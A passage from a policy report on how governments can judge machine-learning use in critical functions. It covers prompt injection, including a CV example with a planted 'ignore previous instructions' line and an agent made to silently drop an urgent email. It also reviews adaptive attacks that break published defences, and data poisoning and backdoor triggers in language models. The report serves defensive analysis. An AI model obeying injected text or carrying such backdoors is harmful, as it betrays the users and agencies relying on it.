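# How governments can decide where to use machine learning in critical public functions

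## What governments are deciding, and why machine learning changes the decision

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Public bodies and the companies they regulate use it to forecast electricity demand, process benefit claims, support medical diagnosis and sort reports of threats for the police. In each case, someone has to decide whether to use the software at all and, if so, how much it may decide without a person.

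The answer matters most in a critical function, meaning a service whose loss or corruption would quickly endanger life, safety, security or the economy. One example is distributing electricity, which is on the *National Critical Functions* list from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The substations, cables and control rooms that deliver the electricity are critical infrastructure. Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure by the effects of the "incapacity or destruction" of systems and assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CISA's definition of a critical function refers to "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". Including corruption is useful here because a model can give wrong answers while every pump and cable works.

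Lists of assets have also proved a poor guide to what matters. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks. Policy has since moved part of the way towards focusing on functions, which is a better basis for decisions about machine learning. An electricity company might use the same language model in its billing chatbot and at its switching desk, but only the second use could cause a blackout.

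Many critical functions depend on operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and signals. Others, such as paying benefits, need only an office network, but people can go hungry if the payments fail.

### How a model learns

A conventional flood-warning program might alert the duty officer when the river passes four metres at a certain gauge. An engineer can read that rule, dispute the threshold, and know what the program will do at 3.9 metres. To build a machine-learning version, the engineer collects some years of readings of river level, rainfall and soil moisture, and marks which of them came before a flood. The model starts as a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, or billions in large systems. A training procedure runs the past readings through the formula, measures how far each answer is from what happened, and adjusts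 the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the answers are close on average. The trained model is defined by the final numbers rather than by a rule someone wrote, and engineers can seldom translate those numbers back into a rule.

The examples therefore serve as an incomplete specification, since they supply the right answer only for the cases somebody recorded. Testing has the same limit. Engineers hold back part of the data and count how often the trained model gets it right, which gives a fair estimate of its accuracy on inputs of the same kind but no guarantee for the many others. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 dots, with 256 possible shades for each dot, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Conventional programs face as many inputs and also have plenty of bugs, but their written rules let an engineer reason about a whole class of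 inputs at once, such as every river level below four metres, which is rarely possible with a large trained model.

According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), officials can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, but when a machine learning model suggests refusing someone a benefit, they may be unable to explain the reasoning or even reproduce it. Large language models, which generate text in reply to text, can also answer the same question differently on different days, because their developers usually build in some randomness.

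### Error, attack and loss of service

A machine-learning system can let a function down in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

A machine learning model can become unreliable without anyone attacking it. If a factory changes its production process while its maintenance model still reflects the old one, the model can become less accurate and raise false alarms, which distract operators and may stop the plant unnecessarily. Engineers call this drift. CISA and eight other security agencies, representing seven countries in total, include it among the risks in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

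In an attack, someone deliberately makes a model give a wrong answer. The standard example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape placed so that a self-driving car's model misclassifies it as a different signal, though a human driver would see a slightly vandalised stop sign.

Loss of service means that the system gives no answer. CISA and its partners warn that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. If the connection drops or the vendor shuts the service down, the operator must run the equipment another way, and staff who have relied on the software for years may no longer know how.

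Machine learning systems can fail through accidental error, attack or outage, and a vendor's accuracy figure helps a government assess only the first. Attackers choose inputs because they are unlike the test data, so the figure can't establish how the model will perform under attack.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes failures of the AI that operators install from the malicious use of AI against them. The second danger falls outside the decision, because an electricity company faces AI-assisted hackers whether or not it adopts any AI itself.

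The policy literature first focused on attacks on machine learning. Around 2019, Sven Herpig argued in interface's *Securing Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning gives attackers openings that conventional software lacks. The agency running a system cannot control many of these openings, he wrote, because its training data may come from third parties. He also noted that when several models rely on one another, one compromised model could cause a chain of wrong decisions. In August 2019, Marcus Comiter argued in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* that the patterns models learn are "relatively brittle" and that attackers can create endless variations that no finite set of training data contains. He wanted regulators to make security compliance mandatory for government and other high-risk uses, including a suitability test before deployment to determine how much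 machine learning, if any, a function should use. Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020) then gave policymakers a primer on the subject.

Arnold and Toner (2021) later warned in *AI Accidents* that even advanced systems could fail unpredictably, without any attacker, and cripple the power plants or hospitals that use them. Models in 2026 handle far more variation than the image classifiers Comiter had in mind, but they are also used in many more places. In *Load-Bearing*, a resilience agenda for AI in US infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) still judge that adoption is outpacing safeguards.

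### How much the system decides

The same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on its level of use, meaning how much it decides. At the lowest level, it gives advice. For example, it forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, and a planner weighs the forecast with other information. At the next level, it makes a decision that a person reviews, such as proposing a switching sequence that an engineer approves or rejects. At the highest level, it controls the equipment automatically, and people learn what it did afterwards.

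CISA and its partners report that some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or holding a process in a known safe state. They advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, because problems with these systems can escalate before operators notice them. They also think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Their guidance places language models mostly on the business side of a company, where they may work on data exported from the plant, and smaller predictive models nearer the machinery.

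The boundary between advice and decision is hard to enforce. US federal agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses of AI, and a use counts as high-impact only if the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies' 2025 returns listed 110 uses that looked high-impact at first but that the agencies decided were not. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis.

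Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that when software informs a human, it can be very hard to tell whether its output is the principal basis for a decision. It is much easier, she said, to establish whether AI is part of the decision process at all. The second test would cover more uses, some of them trivial. For critical functions, covering too many uses seems better than covering too few, because software whose advice everyone follows is in practice making the decision.

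### User, buyer and regulator

A government is a user of machine learning when its own staff rely on a model, a buyer when a contractor supplies one, and a regulator when a private company runs the function. These roles overlap but carry different powers. A user can change how much it uses the system or switch it off. A buyer has only the rights in its contract. A regulator often doesn't know at first which systems are in use, and much US infrastructure is privately owned.

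On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission took up a requirement that utilities report on their AI twice a year, including whether each system is classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due in 60 days. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) describes the requirement as among the first of its kind in the country. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reported that the utilities already used AI in facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, so the regulator was asking them to list decisions they had already made.

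The figures on government's own use are better, though they need careful reading. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to list every use from pre-deployment to retirement, including AI inside other products and systems that third parties built for them. Agencies reported 3,611 uses, not counting the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which are exempt. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the growth as 105%, from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings puts it at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Neither rate is a reliable measure of adoption. NASA's count, for example, rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting of research projects, with no major change in use.

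The makeup of the list is more informative than its length:

| Measure, 2025 federal inventory | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in pilot or full deployment | 1,818 of 3,611 | Global Government Forum |
| High-impact uses | 445 (12.3%) | Brookings |
| Deployed high-impact uses lacking some required risk information | over 85% | Brookings |
| Deployed uses involving contractors, where agencies gave details | 72% | Brookings |
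| Veterans Affairs uses in health and medical services | 166 (45%) | Brookings |
| Social Security uses in service delivery and benefits | 17 (52%) | Brookings |

About half of the entries were live in some form, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The contractor figure suggests that government buys these systems more often than it builds them, although most entries in the full inventory left out this information. The missing risk information is the most troubling figure, because outsiders cannot tell whether all the safeguards are in place for most of the more consequential deployed uses. It does not prove that agencies skipped them.

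Private operators do not report to this inventory, and the evidence on them is thinner. According to CSET, operators have used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years, notably in cyber defence. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities now use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but that outputs that are uneven or that nobody can audit are holding back wider deployment. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

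### The alternative also fails

None of this shows that a government should refuse to use machine learning, because the alternatives also have weaknesses. People get tired, and fixed rules go out of date. People can also be fooled, as in the example Comiter uses as an analogy for a fooled model. Before D-Day, the Allies set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German analysts took them for an invasion force. The right comparison is between the machine-learning system and the best alternative the operator could realistically have, which may be a person, a simpler program, or both.

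CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established tool would meet their need before turning to AI. Their fictional worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets include cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Those targets are relative to current performance, but a cheap vibration alarm might achieve most of that gain, so the model should also beat the alarm.

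In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 generators will fail in the coming month. The model flags 9 of those 10, but it also flags 5% of the 990 sound ones, or about 50 machines. Because failures are rare, only 9 of its 59 alarms are real, even though it catches 90% of failures. The vibration alarm catches 6 of the 10 and flags 10 sound machines. The model therefore catches three more failures but leads to 40 more needless inspections, which makes it the better choice if preventing a failure is worth more than about 13 inspections. That is surely true for a hospital's generator, but it may well not be for an office's backup unit.

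The calculation so far covers only accidental error. The vibration alarm keeps working when the vendor's cloud service is down, and an attacker has to get near the generator to fool it. Those advantages belong in the comparison too, although the operator will have no test score for them.

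## Attack surface and inputs the operator does not control

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can influence it or take information from it. Machine learning usually enlarges that surface, and how much depends largely on where the data come from. An attacker who wants to fool a generator's vibration alarm has to get near the generator. If a model predicts generator failure from vibration readings, maintenance logs and a weather feed, the attacker has more ways to interfere, because false data in any of them may change the prediction.

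A benefits agency that uses a language model to read claimants' letters and update their files can be attacked in several ways. Anyone who can post a letter can add text to the model's input. Someone who alters the training data can make the finished model misbehave, an attack known as data poisoning. The model itself is a file that a thief can copy. Outsiders can also study its answers through its interfaces, the web pages and software connections that people and programs use to send it questions. The tools connected to the model, here the case files and perhaps the payment system, determine how much damage a wrong answer can do.

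Keeping a model and its data secret makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. Comiter's Belfer Center paper describes the options open to attackers with different levels of access. Someone who has stolen the model can use standard optimisation software to find inputs that fool it. Someone who has only the training data can train a copy, and inputs that fool the copy often fool the original. An attacker with neither can compile similar data, or send queries to the live service and learn from its outputs. An attacker who cannot see the outputs can still use trial and error. Comiter adds that armed forces face a further problem because they lose equipment in battle, and an enemy may capture a drone with the model on board.

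A system can have a large attack surface and still be unlikely to be attacked. Exposure is whether outsiders can reach a part of the system, vulnerability is whether reaching it lets them cause harm, and likelihood is how likely anyone is to try. A public web form that accepts only a date of birth is exposed but hardly vulnerable. If one altered sensor reading could fool a model, the model is vulnerable, but it is barely exposed when the sensor is behind two locked doors. A town library's chatbot may be both exposed and vulnerable without anyone trying to attack it.

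Security tests mostly measure how vulnerable a system is to attack, so the operator has to supply figures for how many attacks it will face. In a hypothetical example, an agency's mailbox receives 5,000 messages a day, one in 1,000 is hostile, and 0.5% of hostile messages succeed. That makes five attempts a day and one success about every 40 days. The agency can count its messages and test its model, but it usually has to guess the share of messages that are hostile.

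### Who can shape the input

Operators can judge exposure better if they grade each input by who is able to shape it.

| Who can shape the input | Example | What the operator can expect |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Pressure reading from a sensor inside a locked plant | Past data are a fair guide while the locks and the network hold |
| A natural process | Rainfall in a flood forecast | Conditions may drift away from the training data, but rain does not search for the model's weak points |
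| The public | Emails and claim forms | Most are honest, and the hostile ones arrive by the same route |
| An adversary | Radar signals from an enemy's aircraft | The people with most reason to fool the model supply its data |

An uncontrolled input is data that a system must act on but that people outside the operator's authority can shape. The last two rows fit this definition. An input's grade has to reflect every step between what is being measured and the model. Rainfall is natural, but anyone could falsify the reading from a gauge in an open field by pouring water into it. A grade can also change without anyone intending it. For example, a company controls an engineer's internal report until the engineer pastes a customer's email into it.

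Comiter's example of the worst case is a military system that classifies an adversary's aircraft by their radar signatures, the patterns in the radio waves that each type reflects. Even if the defending country collects its own training data, encrypts them and detects every intrusion, so that the adversary never sees the data or the model, the adversary still owns the aircraft. It can record their signatures with its own radar, train a classifier on the recordings, and look for changes to the aircraft that make this copy misclassify them. Attacks that work on a copy often work on the original, so some of those changes may also work against the defender's system. Comiter concludes that machine learning may not suit such a use if the assessors judge the system easy to attack.

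This is a thought experiment, and it leaves out some practical difficulties. Comiter notes elsewhere in the paper that attacks on physical objects may need coarser changes, because sensors lose fine detail. The altered aircraft must also still fly, and the adversary may be unable to test it against the real classifier before a battle. Disguised aircraft would also cause problems for a classifier with hand-written rules or a person at a radar screen, but machine learning adds the danger that a small change, meaningless to a person, might be enough to cause an error. The main point still holds. Encryption and intrusion detection protect the data the defender stores, but they don't stop an adversary from altering the objects that the data describe.

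A model that reads a pressure sensor inside a locked plant may be just as easy to fool, but an attacker would first have to get through the fence, recruit an employee or break into the network. Ordinary security measures guard against all three.

Email from the public lies between the two. Suppose an agency uses an agent, a language model that can use tools to carry out tasks, to handle its mailbox. A hostile sender needs no aircraft or key, pays almost nothing per message and can keep trying. The reply may show how close the last attempt came. The sender can also include instructions to the model in the email, which a pilot cannot do with a radar signature.

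### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows this instruction, the candidate has taken control of part of the recruiter's system without logging in to it.

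Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which someone types a command into a field meant for data, such as a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands to the database separately from the data, so that it never runs the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Developers can train it to give the recruiter's words more weight, or put markers around the CV, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning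 that an outsider can trick it into using powers the outsider lacks.

### Whether developers can patch the weakness

Comiter made a broader form of this argument in a 2019 Belfer Center paper. Programmers can patch an ordinary bug, but Comiter argued that they cannot patch the brittleness of learned patterns, because it comes from the way models learn. David C's version rests on one specific mechanism. Both accept that operators can reduce the risk. A deployment decision should depend on how much they can reduce it, and whether the reduction would hold against an attacker who has studied the defence.

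In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. But researchers commonly test defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or use automated attacks that are not designed for the defence being tested.

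Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack to each defence. Their software repeatedly generated candidate texts, scored how well each one worked and used the scores to produce better ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time under these attacks.

Two of the defences mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request to keep the model on its task. Attacks from a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% for standard attacks to 96% for adapted ones. The researchers also tested four filters, which are separate models that inspect text entering or leaving the main one. Three let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks and the fourth let through 71%.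 Combining filters did not solve the problem. Keeping a defence's design secret gave only modest protection. One defence failed 76% of the time against attackers who did not know how it worked and 95% of the time against those who did.

The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show that these defences can fail but not how much effort a real attacker would need. They say filters are still useful against unsophisticated attempts. A supplier's claim that only 1% of attacks succeed is weak evidence for a buyer unless the testers knew the defence and were free to adapt their attacks to it.

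*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger test of agents, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, contestants had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker's marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary, which still looks normal to the user.

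Contestants' attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between the models' resistance and their scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant, so an agency should not assume that a more capable model will also be safer.

Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for attacks made in a single exchange, because contestants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information. But the rates also include every clumsy first attempt, which lowers them. Contestants eventually succeeded against even Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

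That last result makes an attack different from a random fault. A part that fails once in 200 uses will probably work next time, but an attacker who finds a text that works can send it again. In the hypothetical mailbox, the first success might take 40 days. If the attackers then use that text in all five daily messages and it works half the time, they will succeed two or three times a day until somebody notices.

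Newer models resist attacks much better. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported results on a new set of attacks from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against the most resistant model from any other developer and 43.9% of the time against one OpenAI model. The choice of supplier evidently matters, although Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion.

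Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who had refined their methods over many attempts. The table gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded when the models were set to reason before acting.

| Setting, with attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (200) | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
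| Operating a computer through its screen (200) | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web (10) | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards check incoming material for hidden instructions, and in the browser test they also block actions that look dangerous. Without safeguards, the share of attempted attacks that succeeded in the coding test fell from 7.03% to 0.56% between the two releases.

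The 0.56% average can mislead, however, because the successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios that each broke several times. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but only 13 broke. A government department deploying one agent has, in effect, one scenario. It needs to test its own system, because an average over other people's systems won't show whether that system is likely to break repeatedly.

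The zero for web browsing is the best result in the table, but it does not guarantee that attacks will always fail. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, seeing no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The attackers had only ten attempts at each scenario. In the coding test, the attacking software had been refined against earlier models, so it had not fully adapted to Opus 5. Anthropic points out that its attackers also had advantages, because outsiders rarely know the target system in such detail and they risk detection with each attempt.

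Attack success rates can depend heavily on the test. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment had failed. When the same model worked through a graphical screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Anthropic's July coding test, 7% of attempts against the later Opus 4.8 succeeded. The models and tests differ, so these results do not show that resistance declined, but they suggest that a zero success rate should carry little weight outside the conditions that produced it.

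Comiter was right that there is no ordinary patch. Nobody has closed off prompt injection the way programmers closed off SQL injection, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that a full solution may never come. Developers have still made progress, cutting attack success rates roughly tenfold between releases. The remaining risk may well be acceptable for sorting a parks department's mail, but the operator of a critical function should assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and limit what that attack can reach.

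### Rules for limiting what an attack can do

David C recommends putting most of the effort into safeguards outside the model. For example, ordinary software can block any payment above a set amount, whatever the model has read. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also advises operators to log what the model reads and which tools it tries to use, because attackers usually need several attempts and a run of failed tool calls may reveal them.

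David C's most useful advice is a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. At the benefits agency, a model reading a claimant's letter could then do only what the claimant could do through the agency's website. It might look up that claimant's case or submit a change of address for checking, but it could not approve a payment. David C says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

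Ordinary access controls do not achieve this on their own. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take. An agent using a clerk's login has all the clerk's permissions while it reads every letter, including any written to manipulate it.

David C applies the rule to language models, but it also helps with the radar example, where the enemy pilot supplies the radar signature. If the air defences automatically hold fire whenever the classifier reports a civilian aircraft, a pilot who can fool the classifier can stop them from firing. If the classifier's output only appears on an officer's screen, alongside the aircraft's speed and course, the pilot gains much less by fooling it.

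Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that is easier to audit. It applies until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all of them should not run on its own. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

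Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. A spam message instructs the assistant to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and send them to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send messages only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

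An ambulance service could use the rule in the same way. An agent that reads text messages from the public, looks up patients' records and dispatches crews would have all the listed properties. The service could take away its power to dispatch and have it prepare each case for a human dispatcher instead. A water company's maintenance agent could keep its access and its power to act if it read only reports by the company's own engineers, provided the company can keep outside text away from it.

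The rule has a gap that matters more in an ambulance control room than in an office. Meta says that following it does not protect against "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. But someone could die if a dispatcher relies on a false summary. An agent with no power to act could still drop a cardiac arrest from the queue, just as the assistant in the competition dropped the deadline email, and the dispatcher would see nothing wrong. Even if its agent complied with the rule, the ambulance service would need another way for urgent messages to reach a person. Meta also warns that people may approve an agent's requests without reading them.

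### Why attackers might not bother

Criminals and hostile states can already use stolen passwords, unpatched software and dishonest employees, so it is reasonable to ask why they would bother to fool a model.

That doubt is well founded for the locked plant. An intruder who can falsify the pressure reading can probably operate the valve directly, so the company should spend on passwords and network security before it worries about the model. Much of that spending also protects the model. Comiter notes in his Belfer Center paper that attackers often use ordinary hacking to get the data or model file that makes a more specialised attack easier.

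Comiter argued that attacking a model need not take much expertise. He pointed to deepfakes, fake videos that depend on advanced machine learning. Amateurs made them in large numbers once somebody had packaged the method in an app. He thought that turning existing attack software into a similar one-click tool would be "a weekend project". Prompt injection takes even less expertise, because the attacker can write it in plain English.

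Attackers have the least reason to use ordinary hacking when outsiders can supply a system's inputs. Sending an email is easier than breaking into a mail server, and it does not set off an intrusion alarm. The adversary in the radar example can also attack without hacking, and better network security would not prevent it.

The frequency of attacks by these routes is much less certain. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their success rates as the frequency of real attacks, and David C says that prompt injection is reported regularly but gives no count. Even a low count would not be very reassuring. According to David C, SQL injection came to light in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. Attackers may similarly be ignoring agents today because few agents yet control anything worth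 attacking. For a critical function, it is therefore safer to base the level of use on the agent's exposure and the harm it could do, and to use estimates of likelihood to decide which weaknesses to fix first.

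## Dependence on suppliers of data, models and hosting

Supplier dependence is reliance on data, models, software or hosting that another organisation can change, corrupt or withdraw. An agency that screens every letter its model processes can still have problems if the model was faulty when it arrived, or if the company running it changes it or cuts off access.

The benefits agency's letter-reading model may depend on several organisations. A developer trains a general-purpose language model on an enormous dataset, much of it gathered from the public web. This is called a pretrained model because others will adapt it. A contractor then fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples, here old letters paired with the correct way to handle them. The developer and contractor both use software libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. A cloud company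 hosts the finished model on its servers, and the developer occasionally replaces it with a new version.

| Link | What the supplier can change | What a third party could corrupt | What the agency can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | Which texts go in | Public web pages, labels | Usually very little |
| Pretrained model | Its behaviour, by retraining it | The file, in storage or during download | Its answers to test questions, and the file itself if the developer releases it |
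| Software libraries | Any line of code, at the next release | A contributor's account, or a package with a similar name | The code, if it is open source, though it may run to millions of lines |
| Fine-tuning | The examples and settings | Examples that came from outside | Everything, if the contract gives it the data |
| Hosting | Access, filters, price | Accounts and network connections | Its own queries and whatever logs the host provides |
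| Updates | The whole model | The delivery channel | The new version, if it can test before accepting |

The agency has the least insight into the pretrained model, even though that model accounts for most of the system's behaviour. The agency can read every fine-tuning example, but it can do little more than test the pretrained model.

Corruption means that someone deliberately makes a component misbehave. The system keeps working and may pass all its tests, so the agency might not find out until the attacker uses the weakness.

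When a developer changes a hosted model without notice, the aim is usually to improve it, but the agency's results can shift even though nobody at the agency decided to change anything. Average accuracy can hide new mistakes. Suppose an agency tests both versions on 1,000 old letters. The old version handles 960 correctly and the new one 965. If the new version corrects 35 of the old one's 40 mistakes, it must also make 30 new ones. If those 30 letters all come from claimants who write in Spanish, the agency has a serious problem even though accuracy rose. It could find the problem by comparing the versions letter by letter, provided it knows the model has changed and can stay on the old version while it checks.

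A supplier may withdraw its service because it goes bankrupt, drops a product or falls out with the agency using it. The agency will know immediately, and the harm depends on how much warning it gets and how long it needs to replace the system.

### Poison in shared resources

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) makes the general case for worrying about corruption of shared machine learning resources. Developers share datasets, pretrained models and libraries because making their own would cost too much. In 2016, Google's engineers found that neural networks could cut the code of their translation service from 500,000 lines to 500, but those 500 lines relied on TensorFlow, a library of 2.5 million lines. Thousands of people around the world contribute to such libraries, and a flaw that one of them introduces can spread to every product that uses the code.

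Lohn traced the suppliers of a hypothetical language system to show how far its dependence on them extends. The system used a library from the company Hugging Face. Almost a thousand people had contributed to that library, which also depended on other libraries from Google and Facebook. Microsoft's GitHub stored much of the code, Facebook supplied data, and Amazon distributed the pretrained models. Lohn thought it "virtually impossible" for a developer to find out who had shaped every component.

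Attackers have already compromised ordinary software through the third-party code it relies on. A volunteer who took over Event-Stream, a library that programmers downloaded two million times a week, altered it to steal Bitcoin. In 2016 an undergraduate published packages with names similar to those of popular ones and got code onto 23 US government accounts and two military ones.

Researchers had meanwhile shown that datasets and models could contain similar traps. One team made tiny changes to pictures of frogs, left every label correct, and still caused a model trained on them to mistake planes for frogs. Others built pretrained models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. One such model classified reviews as positive or negative, and worked normally unless a review contained an odd letter combination such as "cf". Retraining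 the model on new data could leave the backdoor in place.

Lohn's argument is weakest when it compares models with ordinary software, because criminals and spies had attacked ordinary software, while the attacks on models came from laboratories. He accepted that nobody knew exactly how serious the risk was. The comparison still holds for machine-learning libraries, which are ordinary software. TensorFlow's security page listed two vulnerabilities for 2019 and 34 for 2020.

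Lohn wanted the government to keep a repository of trusted versions, or at least a list of critical components with their hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. In 2021, machine-learning libraries often did not check hashes, or used a method that experts had known for 15 years was broken. Checking hashes is easy and stops an attacker from swapping the file during download. It does not protect against a model that its developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because that model's file would still match its hash.

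### How many documents an attacker needs

An attacker who wants to poison a large language model has to plant text where its developer will collect it. Researchers used to state the amount needed as a percentage of the training data. In one earlier experiment, 0.1% was enough. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Larger models therefore looked safer, because they train on more text.

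Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training text and ran every combination three times.

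Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers scored how unpredictable the generated text was, with a rise of 50 marking noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the score rose by more than 200 at every model size. The largest models were not protected by having seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

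For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Spot checks would be very unlikely to find them. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 would be poisoned, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing one.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

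Making a model produce gibberish is a crude goal, however, and 250 documents may not be enough to make it approve one person's benefit claims. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Their largest model is also small by today's standards. The study still undermines the reassurance that a supplier's dataset is too big to poison.

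### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make matters worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) relied on the fact that one copy of a language model can pass a trait to another through text with no visible connection to that trait. They told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German.

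A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 poisoned lists with 100,000 clean ones that the unmodified model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for as many steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect. Even training on 20 times as many poisoned lists alone produced German at most 4% of the time.

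Clarke and colleagues think the clean data clarify what causes the German. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so their effects can't be separated. Training tends to link the German to the task, which is more prominent, and the German does not show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the name as the remaining explanation.

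They offer a simple formula for the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

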